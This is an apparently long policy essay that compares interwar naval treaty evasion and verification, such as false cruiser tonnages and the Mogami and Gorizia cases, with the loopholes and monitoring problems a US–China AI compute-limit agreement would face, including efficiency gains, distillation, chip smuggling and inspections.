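Japan went furthest in improving its weapons and tactics. This effort included the night exercises that led to the collisions of 1927 and the torpedo armament of its cruisers. Each Mogami-class cruiser had twelve 24-inch torpedo tubes and carried spare torpedoes, which no other navy's cruisers did. In the 1930s Japanese engineers also developed a torpedo that burned oxygen instead of compressed air, had a longer range than other torpedoes and left almost no wake. A torpedo could sink a battleship but weighed far less than the guns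 that could do the same.

None of the treaties limited land-based aircraft, so the Japanese navy developed long-range bombers that could attack an American fleet from shore bases. In December 1941, such bombers sank two British capital ships off Malaya.

### Ships designed for conversion

A navy could also prepare for the limits to expire. In 1934 and 1935 Japan laid down two submarine tenders with hulls designed for conversion into aircraft carriers. As tenders, they did not count towards Japan's carrier allowance. After the treaties expired, Japan rebuilt them as the carriers *Shoho* and *Zuiho*, of about 11,300 tons each. Together they equalled 28 per cent of the carrier tonnage limit that Japan had accepted in 1922.

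Japan later extended the idea to passenger liners. Weapons and Warfare describes a large subsidy to the NYK shipping line for two 24-knot ships with extra height between decks, a stronger main deck and more wiring than a liner needed. Builders could quickly add hangars, lifts and tanks for aviation fuel. But Japan laid these ships down in early 1939, more than two years after the treaties lapsed, so they did not evade the treaties.

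Japan designed the Mogami-class cruisers to use a gap in the rules and to be converted later. The navy could replace their five triple turrets of 6.1-inch guns with five twin turrets of 8-inch guns, and began doing so in 1939. The conversions increased Japan's heavy cruisers from twelve to sixteen, or from 67 to 89 per cent of the eighteen that the London treaty had allowed the United States.

All these ships shortened Japan's breakout time, the time a party needs to gain a meaningful advantage after it stops complying. Changing a cruiser's turrets was much faster than building a cruiser.

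### Stretched rules and false weights

The United States stretched the rules for its first two large carriers, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which it converted from unfinished battlecruisers. The Washington treaty limited such conversions to 33,000 tons, but these ships displaced about 36,000. The American navy argued that the extra weight fell under the 3,000-ton allowance for protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack. The negotiators had meant that allowance for rebuilding ships already in the fleet, and no other navy applied it to a ship still under construction.

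As *Carrier Evolution IV* explains, the United States counted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as 66,000 tons of its carrier allowance, which left 69,000. In 1927 the General Board proposed to build a 13,800-ton carrier in each of the next five years, which would use exactly that amount. If the Americans had counted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at their full weight, they would have had room for only four of the new carriers.

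Other countries gave false figures. The table compares the weight each navy declared with the ship's actual weight. For the *Nelson*, which was within the limit, the table gives the limit in place of the declared weight.

| Ship | Country | Declared or permitted tons | Actual tons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nelson* | Britain | 35,000 | about 34,000 | −3% |
| *Lexington* | United States | 33,000 | about 36,000 | +9% |
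| *Zara* | Italy | 10,000 | 11,680 | +17% |
| *Littorio* | Italy | 35,000 | about 41,400 | +18% |
| *Bismarck* | Germany | 35,000 | about 41,700 | +19% |
| *Mogami* | Japan | 8,500 | about 11,000 | +29% |

Italy tried to keep its first heavy cruisers close to 10,000 tons but gave up with the four ships of the Zara class, which weighed between 11,300 and 11,700 tons. They had an armour belt about 6 inches thick, which few cruisers within the limit could carry. Italy still declared them at 10,000 tons. It had no ceiling on its total cruiser tonnage, so understating their weight let it build better ships but not more of them. Italy also declared its Littorio-class battleships at the Washington limit of 35,000 tons, though they were more than 6,000 tons over it. Germany, which was outside the Washington system but had its own agreement with Britain, gave the same false weight for the *Bismarck*.

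According to Naval Gazing, the Mogami class was probably the worst violator of the tonnage limits. The designers deliberately planned for 9,500 tons, 1,000 more than Japan declared, and the finished ships unintentionally exceeded the design by about 1,500 tons. British naval architects suspected in 1935 that the published figure was impossible.

According to Hoffman, Japan understated the weight of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, but this did not increase the number of ships it could have. That is true of heavy cruisers, because the London treaty fixed their number at twelve. But the treaty limited light cruisers by total tonnage, so understating their weight did make room for more ships. Japan declared its four Mogami-class light cruisers at a total of 34,000 tons, which would have covered only three at their real weight.

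France broke the treaty openly. The treaty allowed it to build 70,000 tons of new battleships before the end of 1936. When France laid down the 35,000-ton *Richelieu* in 1935, it was already building the *Dunkerque* and a sister ship, and the three together came to almost 90,000 tons. In December 1936, less than three weeks before the treaty expired, it began another 35,000-ton ship, the *Jean Bart*. When Britain objected, the French government replied that Britain had signed a naval agreement with Germany that undid the limits in the peace treaty of 1919, and so, in the French view, could not hold its neighbours to another treaty.

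### The *Tomozuru* and the Fourth Fleet

Japan's attempts to put more weapons on small hulls went badly wrong in 1934. The navy wanted each Chidori-class torpedo boat to displace less than 600 tons, reach 30 knots, and carry three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, nearly the armament of a destroyer. Kobayashi recounts that the first boat was 30 tons heavier than planned and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high. During trials in the autumn of 1933, it rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots. After the yard added bulges to the sides of the hull, the boat passed a second test and the navy accepted it.

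The third boat, the *Tomozuru*, entered service on 24 February 1934. On 12 March it capsized in rough weather while returning from a night exercise. It had a full load of torpedoes above but was low on the fuel and water that would have weighed down the bottom of the hull. Rescuers towed the upturned boat into Sasebo with some of the crew still alive inside, but 100 men died.

The navy then reviewed the stability of its whole fleet. By the end of 1935 it had altered many ships and reconsidered every design under construction. The Chidoris lost two of their four torpedo tubes and received smaller guns. They became about 65 tons heavier and 2 knots slower, and their range fell from 3,000 miles to 1,600. The navy cancelled the sixteen boats it had not yet built.

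A second accident followed on 26 September 1935, when a typhoon caught the Fourth Fleet during manoeuvres about 250 miles off north-eastern Japan. Huge waves broke the bows off two destroyers of about 1,700 tons, the *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*, and damaged many other ships, including the *Ryujo*. Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident* reports that two months earlier a naval engineer had found wrinkles in the plating of a similar destroyer and advised the navy to reconsider sending the class on manoeuvres. His superior refused, for fear of embarrassment, and had only that one ship strengthened.

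Investigators concluded that the hulls were too weak, and that later cruisers, destroyers and carriers also needed strengthening. Dockyards stripped many small ships of nearly all their plates and went back to rivets for the most important joints, because they had not yet mastered welding. They finished most of the work by the end of 1936 and the rest by the end of 1938. On the Mogamis, firing the guns cracked welds in the hull, and the bulges that the navy added for stability slowed the ships by about 2 knots.

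Kobayashi attributes both accidents partly to treaties that made Japan demand more fighting power from every ton. The link is direct for the *Tomozuru*, because the navy made it small enough to avoid the limits of 1930. It is weaker for the destroyers, which had been in service for seven years when the typhoon struck. No treaty limited destroyer tonnage when Japan designed them, but the navy made them unusually powerful to make up for its shortage of battleships, so the battleship ratio influenced their design only indirectly.

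### How far evasion shifted the balance

Japan gained more from the cruiser race than from understating the tonnage of its ships. Even if it had hidden 3,000 tons in each of its twelve heavy cruisers and four Mogamis, which is more than anyone has shown, it would have gained 48,000 tons. By 1927 it was 121,000 tons above 60 per cent of American strength in modern cruisers, without breaking any rule. Hoffman blames this on the absence of a limit and on Congress, which would not pay for more ships. He credits the London treaty with keeping the American position from getting worse.

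Hoffman also finds no sign that the extra tonnage decided any battle. Japan won several night actions around Guadalcanal in 1942, but he attributes them to better tactics, training and weapons. He is persuasive about the false weights, but the Japanese navy had worked on night fighting and torpedoes partly to make up for the treaty ratio, so finding lawful ways around the limits did help Japan, at least for a while.

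The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) concluded that countries had honoured the naval treaties and that even the most violated agreements had not led to a sudden shift in the balance of power. The first conclusion is too generous, since the *Littorio* and the *Mogami* both exceeded treaty weight limits, but the second fits the tonnages better. The study also found that suspicion itself did harm. American officials came to believe rumours that Japan was secretly fortifying its Pacific islands, which made them doubt that it would keep any agreement. Japanese records later did not support the rumours.

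Evasion did not end the treaty system. When Japan left, it complained about the ratio, not about other countries' cheating. Japan's own lawful evasion had probably helped to keep it in the system, and Yamanashi had cited the prospect of more as one reason to accept the London terms. The navy as a whole had accepted fewer battleships more easily while it could build as many cruisers as it liked. The London treaty removed that freedom, and the navy soon came out against renewing the treaty.

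## What a compute limit would leave open

Chinese AI companies show that a laggard can stay close to the leader with much less compute. China has about a ninth of the American total by Parrack's estimate, yet its best models are only months behind. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China trailed by six to twelve months in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on important benchmarks, or standard tests, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported. Since January, the best models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Benchmark scores can overstate the ability of a model trained with those tests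 in mind, but a ninefold advantage in compute has not given the United States a lead of many years. A treaty that limited only compute would also leave much of what has kept China close unrestricted.

### Work outside the final training run

A cap on training runs would leave most spending on research compute unrestricted. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on final training runs for released models with their total spending on research compute. Final runs took 9.6 per cent of the total at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went on experiments, basic research, generating training data and training models that were never released. Final runs account for a somewhat larger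 share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

The effect of a cap also depends on which stages of training it covers. After the main run, called pre-training, developers train a model further, for example by having it attempt problems and rewarding success. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on this later stage with a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It also reports that on some benchmarks, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A cap on pre-training alone would have missed most of this progress. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their thresholds in total training operations.

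The compute that developers use to run finished models would be harder to cap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that more compute at that stage improves the answers. It can also produce synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Analysts who estimate the new model's training compute usually leave out the operations that went into the older model. Training on an older model's output can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. A treaty could count the compute used to produce synthetic data towards the cap, but inspectors would then have to find out which of the text written by a company's models had ended up in a training set.

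### Chips made to fit the rules

The nearest documented parallel to the treaty cruiser is a series of chips that Nvidia designed for China. The export rules of October 2022 restricted chips that had both very high processing speed and very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. Denain and Wu note that the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, the chip it replaced for Chinese buyers, but worse memory and interconnect bandwidth.

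The US government tightened the rules in 2023, and late that year Nvidia introduced the H20. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains that the H20 had much less raw computing power, which made it poor for training large models, but that its enhanced memory made it very good at running them. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, agreed in July to license it, and has since licensed the H200 as well.

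Nvidia's designers, like the designers of the 10,000-ton cruisers, concentrated on what the rules did not count. But Nvidia is from the leading country and wanted the sales, whereas Japan had to design its own cruisers. If China signed a treaty, Chinese chipmakers would have the same motive to design around its rules.

Memory is becoming more important because companies increasingly use AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. A limit set only in operations per second would not have covered that improvement.

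### More from the same compute

Better methods would weaken a cap much faster than better chips would. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a developer that stays at the cap has 27 times the effective compute after three years. A threefold yearly gain was the usual estimate for language models up to 2023. Newer estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

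| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Effective compute after three years at a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size held fixed | 1.6 times | not given | 4 times |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running models, pooled with training | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 | 16 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 216 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, a best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 1,000 times |
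| MIRI | Matching a level already reached, a forecast | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 8,000 times |

The lowest figure comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and the next lowest from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), put 179 models on a single scale of capability and then compared how much compute they had needed. Anson Ho, who led that work, later surveyed the literature for Epoch AI and arrived at ten times a year. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

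Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, so researchers have few models to work with. One common way to measure efficiency gains is to find the model that reached a given score with the least compute, then see how fast that minimum falls. This can go badly wrong, as an example from Epoch AI shows. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If efficiency kept rising fivefold every month, it would increase about 244 million times in a year (five to the twelfth power).

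MIRI's estimate measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It is a reasonable guide to how quickly a laggard can follow, but it probably overstates how far the leader could advance under a fixed cap. The lower estimates are safer for judging the leader's progress, but even growth of 1.6 times a year would give a developer about four times the effective compute after three years.

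A cap would still slow progress considerably. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Efficiency also triples each year, so effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, or 3,375-fold in three years. With compute capped, efficiency gains alone would raise it 27-fold over the same period.

### Whether efficiency would keep rising under a cap

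Efficiency might also rise more slowly once compute stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed newer techniques from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain.

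They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design, at different sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6-fold in the smallest runs to 26-fold in runs thirty times as large. In their reconstruction, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 per cent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both help mainly in large models. If that holds generally, much of the progress that looks like steady invention came from bigger training runs, and a compute cap would stop it. The weak point is that their largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, and they projected the results to 10^23.

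Research on methods needs compute too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review and small tests by a University of Chicago group, which found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Under a freeze on chips, researchers would compete for a fixed supply, but a cap on the compute used in any single run would still let them do as many smaller experiments as they could afford.

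Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come to a similar view from data on 809 models released up to March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute, and expect progress there to slow significantly if compute no longer grows as it has. But compute was growing throughout the period they studied, so developers had less need to look for ways to use less of it than they would have under a treaty.

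AI itself could supply some of the missing research effort. No battleship ever helped to design the next one, but AI models already do part of the work of AI research. Tadepalli asks what would happen if chips and human researchers both stayed fixed while AI took over more of that work. New ideas get harder to find, so progress can keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the supply of automated research. The test is a ratio:

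growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both growth rates are in natural logarithms per year, equivalent to growing about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. A ratio above 1 means acceleration, and 1.07 is only just above it. Acceleration also requires AI to keep taking over tasks that only people can currently do. Tadepalli's ratio for this second condition is 3.45, which meets it easily.

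When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, progress accelerated in 49 per cent of the simulations, though he warns that this figure is not a probability. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, and a freeze would make such shortages more likely. We cannot tell from the existing data whether a freeze on chips would slow progress more each year or eventually stop slowing it.

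### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation, or training a model on a better one's outputs, has no naval parallel. It does not require access to the rival's weights or methods. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that Anthropic has reported large distillation campaigns by three Chinese laboratories, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported others. Anthropic says MiniMax alone extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models.

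Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much distillation, or training one model on another's answers, reduces the compute a developer needs. DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 62.1 per cent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 33.8 per cent. Distillation thus transfers a good deal of ability, but less to very small models. From this and similar evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably cannot close it. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

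During a slowdown, distillation would help China approach the level at which American companies had stopped, but would do little to take it further. American companies could also keep their best models for selected customers, though they would lose sales. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic asks Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. Anthropic sells the models concerned, so it has a commercial interest in that rule as well as a security one.

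### How soon the laggard could reach parity

Efficiency gains that both countries share do not change the ratio between them. Suppose the leader starts with nine times the laggard's compute, the leader's efficiency is multiplied by *a* each year and the laggard's by *b*. After *t* years the ratio of effective compute is 9 × (*a*/*b*)^*t*, and it reaches 1 when

*t* = ln 9 ÷ ln(*b*/*a*)

If the laggard's efficiency grows fourfold a year and the leader's threefold, parity takes 2.197 ÷ 0.288, or about 7.6 years. It would take just as long if the laggard's grew 13.3-fold and the leader's tenfold, because only the ratio of the two rates matters. The last column shows how long parity would take if distillation first gave the laggard a one-time tripling of efficiency.

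| Leader's yearly gain | Laggard's yearly gain | Time to parity from 9 to 1 | Time to parity from 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 times | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 3 times | 4 times | 7.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 23 years | 11.5 years |
| 3 times | 3 times | Never | Never |
| 4 times | 3 times | Never (21 to 1 after three years) | Never (7 to 1 after three years) |

These rates are illustrative, since the published estimates cover the whole field rather than individual countries. Gains may be faster in China. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories concentrated on efficiency partly because they had limited compute and capital. Moonshot, for example, has trained a model to work with 4-bit numbers, which take less memory and processing than the usual formats. Japan's navy worked on torpedoes and night fighting under similar pressure.

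However, the evidence that China will improve faster for years is weak. Epoch AI argues that companies with more compute can test more ideas and pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. American and Chinese developers also learn from each other, and the openly published Chinese models are especially easy to learn from. Chinese developers also did not lead in efficiency in the data that Mertens and colleagues analysed. They estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, while Microsoft, which made mostly small models, used it about 60 times as efficiently.

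Anthropic goes further and calls algorithmic improvements "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". On that view, the leader's advantage in chips also gives it better methods, which widens its relative lead in effective compute. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, so it has reason to stress the value of chips, but Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest the same. Without distillation, China looks unlikely to reach parity in effective compute within a decade.

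### Data centres that could change use

If an agreement limited only research compute, both countries would keep large data centres for running models and could return much of that capacity to research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Companies already move chips between uses. In March 2025, OpenAI borrowed capacity from its research division to serve a rush of new ChatGPT users, according to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha.

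In Parrack's example, the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. If the agreement broke down and both put all their compute into research, American research compute would rise eighteenfold, while China's would only double. By the rough square-root rule, American research would then go three times as fast as Chinese research. Japan's convertible ships had threatened the leading naval powers, but here the leader would hold nearly all the convertible capacity, so China would have more cause to worry about conversion than the United States would.

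Not every chip could switch from running models to training them. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft own some of the compute that runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may be unable to reassign it. Chips like the H20 are also poorly suited to large training runs, though this matters less than it once did because training by trial and error consists largely of running the model, which these chips do well.

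### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have obtained more American chips than the export rules were meant to allow. Anthropic cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That sum is about seven times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research compute in a year, although the two companies mostly rented their compute. The charges concern one alleged scheme, so they do not show the total amount of smuggling.

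Renting chips was simpler and, at least until this year, often legal. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. As of May 2026 the export rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The US Commerce Department moved to close that gap in November.

China's own chip production is also uncertain. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to more than 700,000. Rhodium Group attributed the spread partly to Huawei's use of two little-known design firms to order parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

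These cases show that chips are hard to track, but they are poor evidence of how China would treat a limit it had accepted, because it never accepted the export controls. A treaty would also have to specify which country's total a rented chip counts towards. A warship counted towards the fleet of the country whose flag it flew, but an American company might own a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company used to train a model.

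China would have to hide a great many chips to alter a ratio of nine to one. If its real compute exceeded the declared figure by 29 per cent, as the *Mogami*'s weight did, the ratio would still be about seven to one. To halve the American advantage, China would have to hide as much compute as it declared.

### Leaks in the ceiling and leaks in the ratio

A compute limit would lose its effect as a ceiling faster than a tonnage limit, because better methods get more out of the same compute. If methods made compute only 1.6 times as effective each year, a developer that kept to a fixed cap would gain 29 per cent in effective compute in less than seven months. If they made it three times as effective each year, the same gain would take less than three months. Navies also got more fighting power from each ton, such as through better torpedoes, and nobody has expressed those gains as a yearly rate.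 But navies replaced battleships so rarely that improvements reached the fleet slowly.

Governments could lower the cap as methods improved. To hold effective compute constant while efficiency tripled every year, they would have to lower a cap of 10^24 operations to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. After a little over four years, the cap would reach 10^22, the level below which Scher and colleagues would let anyone train without approval. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the cap would reach that level in two years. Each cut would subject more companies and universities to the limit, and a developer could break it with fewer chips.

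Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their threshold to become more capable, "potentially much more", before their agreement could take effect. The agreement would let the parties change the thresholds. Its ban on research, if it worked, would directly address the largest gap in a compute limit. But a new method can begin as one person's idea, and no naval treaty had to control anything like that.

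The nine-to-one ratio would last longer than the ceiling. Efficiency gains shared by both countries would not change it, and distillation would probably narrow the gap without closing it. A few years into an agreement that limited only compute, AI could therefore be advancing quickly again while China still had a ninth as many chips as the United States.

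## Checking compliance with ships and with chips

Neither the Washington treaty nor the London treaty of 1930 let any party inspect another's ships or shipyards. Each navy declared what it was building, and the others relied on attachés, spies and newspapers to check these declarations. This let them count battleships reliably but not determine their tonnage. An AI agreement would face a similar problem, because counting chips is much easier than finding out what their owners are doing with them.

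### What the navies told each other

The Washington treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, required each party to report the weight and dimensions of each replacement battleship or carrier, the date its government authorised the ship, and the date the builders laid the keel. A party whose yards built a warship for a country outside the treaty had to report that as well. The London treaty extended declarations to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Under the text in NavWeaps, a navy had to declare a ship's type, weight, dimensions and largest gun within a month of laying the keel, and again within a month of completion. This rule did not cover the small torpedo boats that were exempt from the tonnage limits.

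The 1936 treaty set no ratio but required much more disclosure. According to the H.M. Stationery Office text, each party had to send the others its building programme early every year. At least four months before laying a keel, it also had to declare the ship's speed, engine power, guns, torpedo tubes and aircraft. This gave the others time to respond before work began, but they had to keep the details confidential until the builder published them. Japan had not signed, and later refused to disclose its plans.

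Governments also collected information themselves. According to Munson, an American naval officer, the head of US naval intelligence ordered every naval attaché before the 1921 conference to report local opinion about a possible agreement. His staff in Washington compiled figures on foreign naval spending, building programmes and existing warships.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes several officials who thought large ships would be hard to build in secret. The British Admiralty expected in 1921 that it would soon hear of any new battleship or submarine from one source or another. In 1932 it saw no need for inspections to check how many ships a navy had or how large their guns were. The French agreed that a country could hardly lay a keel without the world knowing. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals had time to notice and react. The Admiralty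 admitted that it might miss a small excess in tonnage, but it was confident of noticing a large one.

That confidence was misplaced for cruisers, as the *Mogami* shows. Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American recognition sheet, gives a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of 59 feet 9 inches and a draught of 14 feet 9 inches. A rectangular box of that size would displace about 15,900 tons of seawater. The official weight of 8,500 tons is 54 per cent of that, which is plausible for the slim hull of a fast cruiser, so the declared weight and dimensions were consistent. The ship really weighed about 11,000 tons when new. The extra 2,500 tons would make a hull of that length and beam float only 3 or 4 feet deeper.

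A navy could hide nearly a quarter of a cruiser's weight by understating its draught by a few feet. An attaché on the quay could not easily catch this, because a ship also floats deeper when it is full of fuel. By 1942 American analysts no longer believed the official weight, but their own estimate of 14,000 tons was probably too high, even allowing for later refits.

### The *Gorizia* at Gibraltar

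The British found out about one overweight cruiser by accident. In August 1936 the *Gorizia*, one of Italy's four Zara-class ships, was stationed off Spain during the civil war when an aviation fuel explosion blew out part of its bow. It put into Gibraltar for emergency repairs. According to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a naval history blog, dockyard workers and Royal Navy staff could easily tell that the ship was heavier and better armoured than Italy had declared. They quietly told their superiors, but Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, never raised it with Rome. The blog is a weak source for Eden's part, but its account of the ship fits the weights historians now accept.

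Britain had little to gain from a protest. The treaty limits were due to lapse in four months, and the false figure had not given Italy any extra ships. Exposing cheating is also risky, because other parties may decide that they need not comply either, and the cheater may learn how it was caught and hide the next violation better. Coe and Vaynman call this a disclosure dilemma.

Some suspicious figures probably never became a diplomatic question, because analysts found innocent explanations for them. A ship that looked too powerful for its declared weight might have had lighter engines or thinner armour than they assumed. Expectations about strategy mattered too. Weapons and Warfare says that Germany avoided British protests over the *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* because the British refused to believe that Germany would send them into the open ocean. An analyst who expected the ships to stay in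 the Baltic could have taken the false, unusually shallow draught that Germany declared as a sign that they were designed for coastal waters.

### Why the powers refused inspections

An inspector with access to a dry dock could have determined the *Mogami*'s weight in a day, but would also have seen other things. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1932 Admiralty paper warning that inspections might reveal how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down. Britain could tolerate such low stocks only while nobody else knew about them. The French in particular might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend them against Germany. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

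Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is generally rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a party is complying, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If governments can see enough from outside, they can do without inspections, as the naval powers did for battleships. But an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on air forces, and Britain thought inspectors would see too much. The interwar powers never agreed on such a limit.

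Their model shows how closely a government needs to watch. In simplified notation, a party will not cheat secretly if

*D* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *m*) × *S* ≥ *D* × *q* × *N* − *k*

*D* is the discount factor, as in the earlier model of compliance. In each period, a secret programme has a probability *q* of succeeding, and the other side has a probability *m* of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the agreement saves the two sides compared with having none, *N* is the cheater's gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the most a cheater can lose, multiplied by the probability that the cheating comes to light, either through detection or because the programme succeeds. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain.

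Suppose that *D* is 0.9, *S* is 1, *N* is 4 and *k* is 0.1. If a secret programme has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the other side needs at least a 40 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 20 per cent, the minimum rises to 61 per cent. A secret battleship would have taken years to build, but a secret training run might take weeks, so an AI agreement would need much closer monitoring. The danger of revealing too much sets an upper limit on monitoring. If that limit is below the minimum the condition requires, no agreement is possible.

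The theory fits the battleship limits better than the London treaty. None of the three navies could closely check the London limit on light-cruiser tonnage, which let Japan make room for an extra ship with the Mogami class. Coe and Vaynman would presumably answer that one cruiser was too small a gain to matter, which is roughly what the Admiralty thought.

### What the leader and the laggard have to hide

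In AI, inspections would expose different secrets in the United States and China. Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory might learn methods that Chinese developers lack, which would shorten the American lead. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre could learn which chips China was short of, or trace smuggled chips to their suppliers. If the United States kept its export controls, it could use that information to tighten them.

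Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an extreme example of a weaker party with such fears. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service mainly because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could use what inspectors learned. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons programmes, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. American officials could easily make the same mistake if China refused access to a data centre.

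The leader may have less reason to want monitoring. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, much as the 1936 treaty required for warships. If a large enough lead in AI could become permanent, he argues, this notice would help the laggard catch up or prepare, and the leader would gain little from giving it. By this reasoning, the United States could be harder to persuade than China.

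Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspectors see. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to check a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty included intrusive inspections but protected the most sensitive sites. American negotiators had proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor could identify any banned missile leaving the site but would not reveal the design of permitted ones.

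Daley wants AI monitoring to work in a similar way, so that the inspected side can check exactly what the other has learned. This is hard because technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out. A series of bare reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and analysts could learn more by comparing the reports with satellite images and hiring records. They could also store the data and study it again later with better AI.

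### How many chips exist

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's nuclear declarations are both correct, meaning that everything in them is accurate, and complete, meaning that nothing is missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same test to AI. Navies could be fairly sure that a list of battleships was complete, even if the stated weights were false. With chips, completeness is harder to check than correctness.

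**Production and sales records** count chips as they leave the factory and follow them from owner to owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that companies document every transfer and storage of components, while inspectors and cameras in the factories check for unauthorised production. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so there are few factories to watch. But the records would miss chips sold before tracking began, and smugglers would try to keep theirs out. China's output is a particular problem because outside estimates of it vary widely. The method needs no new technology, but China would have to open its chip factories, and Taiwan and other producers would have to cooperate.

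**Inspectors in data centres** could already count the chips and compare serial numbers with sales records, but they would see only the buildings that a country had declared. Scher and colleagues would therefore allow challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a site it suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar provision, but no member has used it. Governments may hesitate to demand an inspection that could find nothing or lead the other side to demand one in return.

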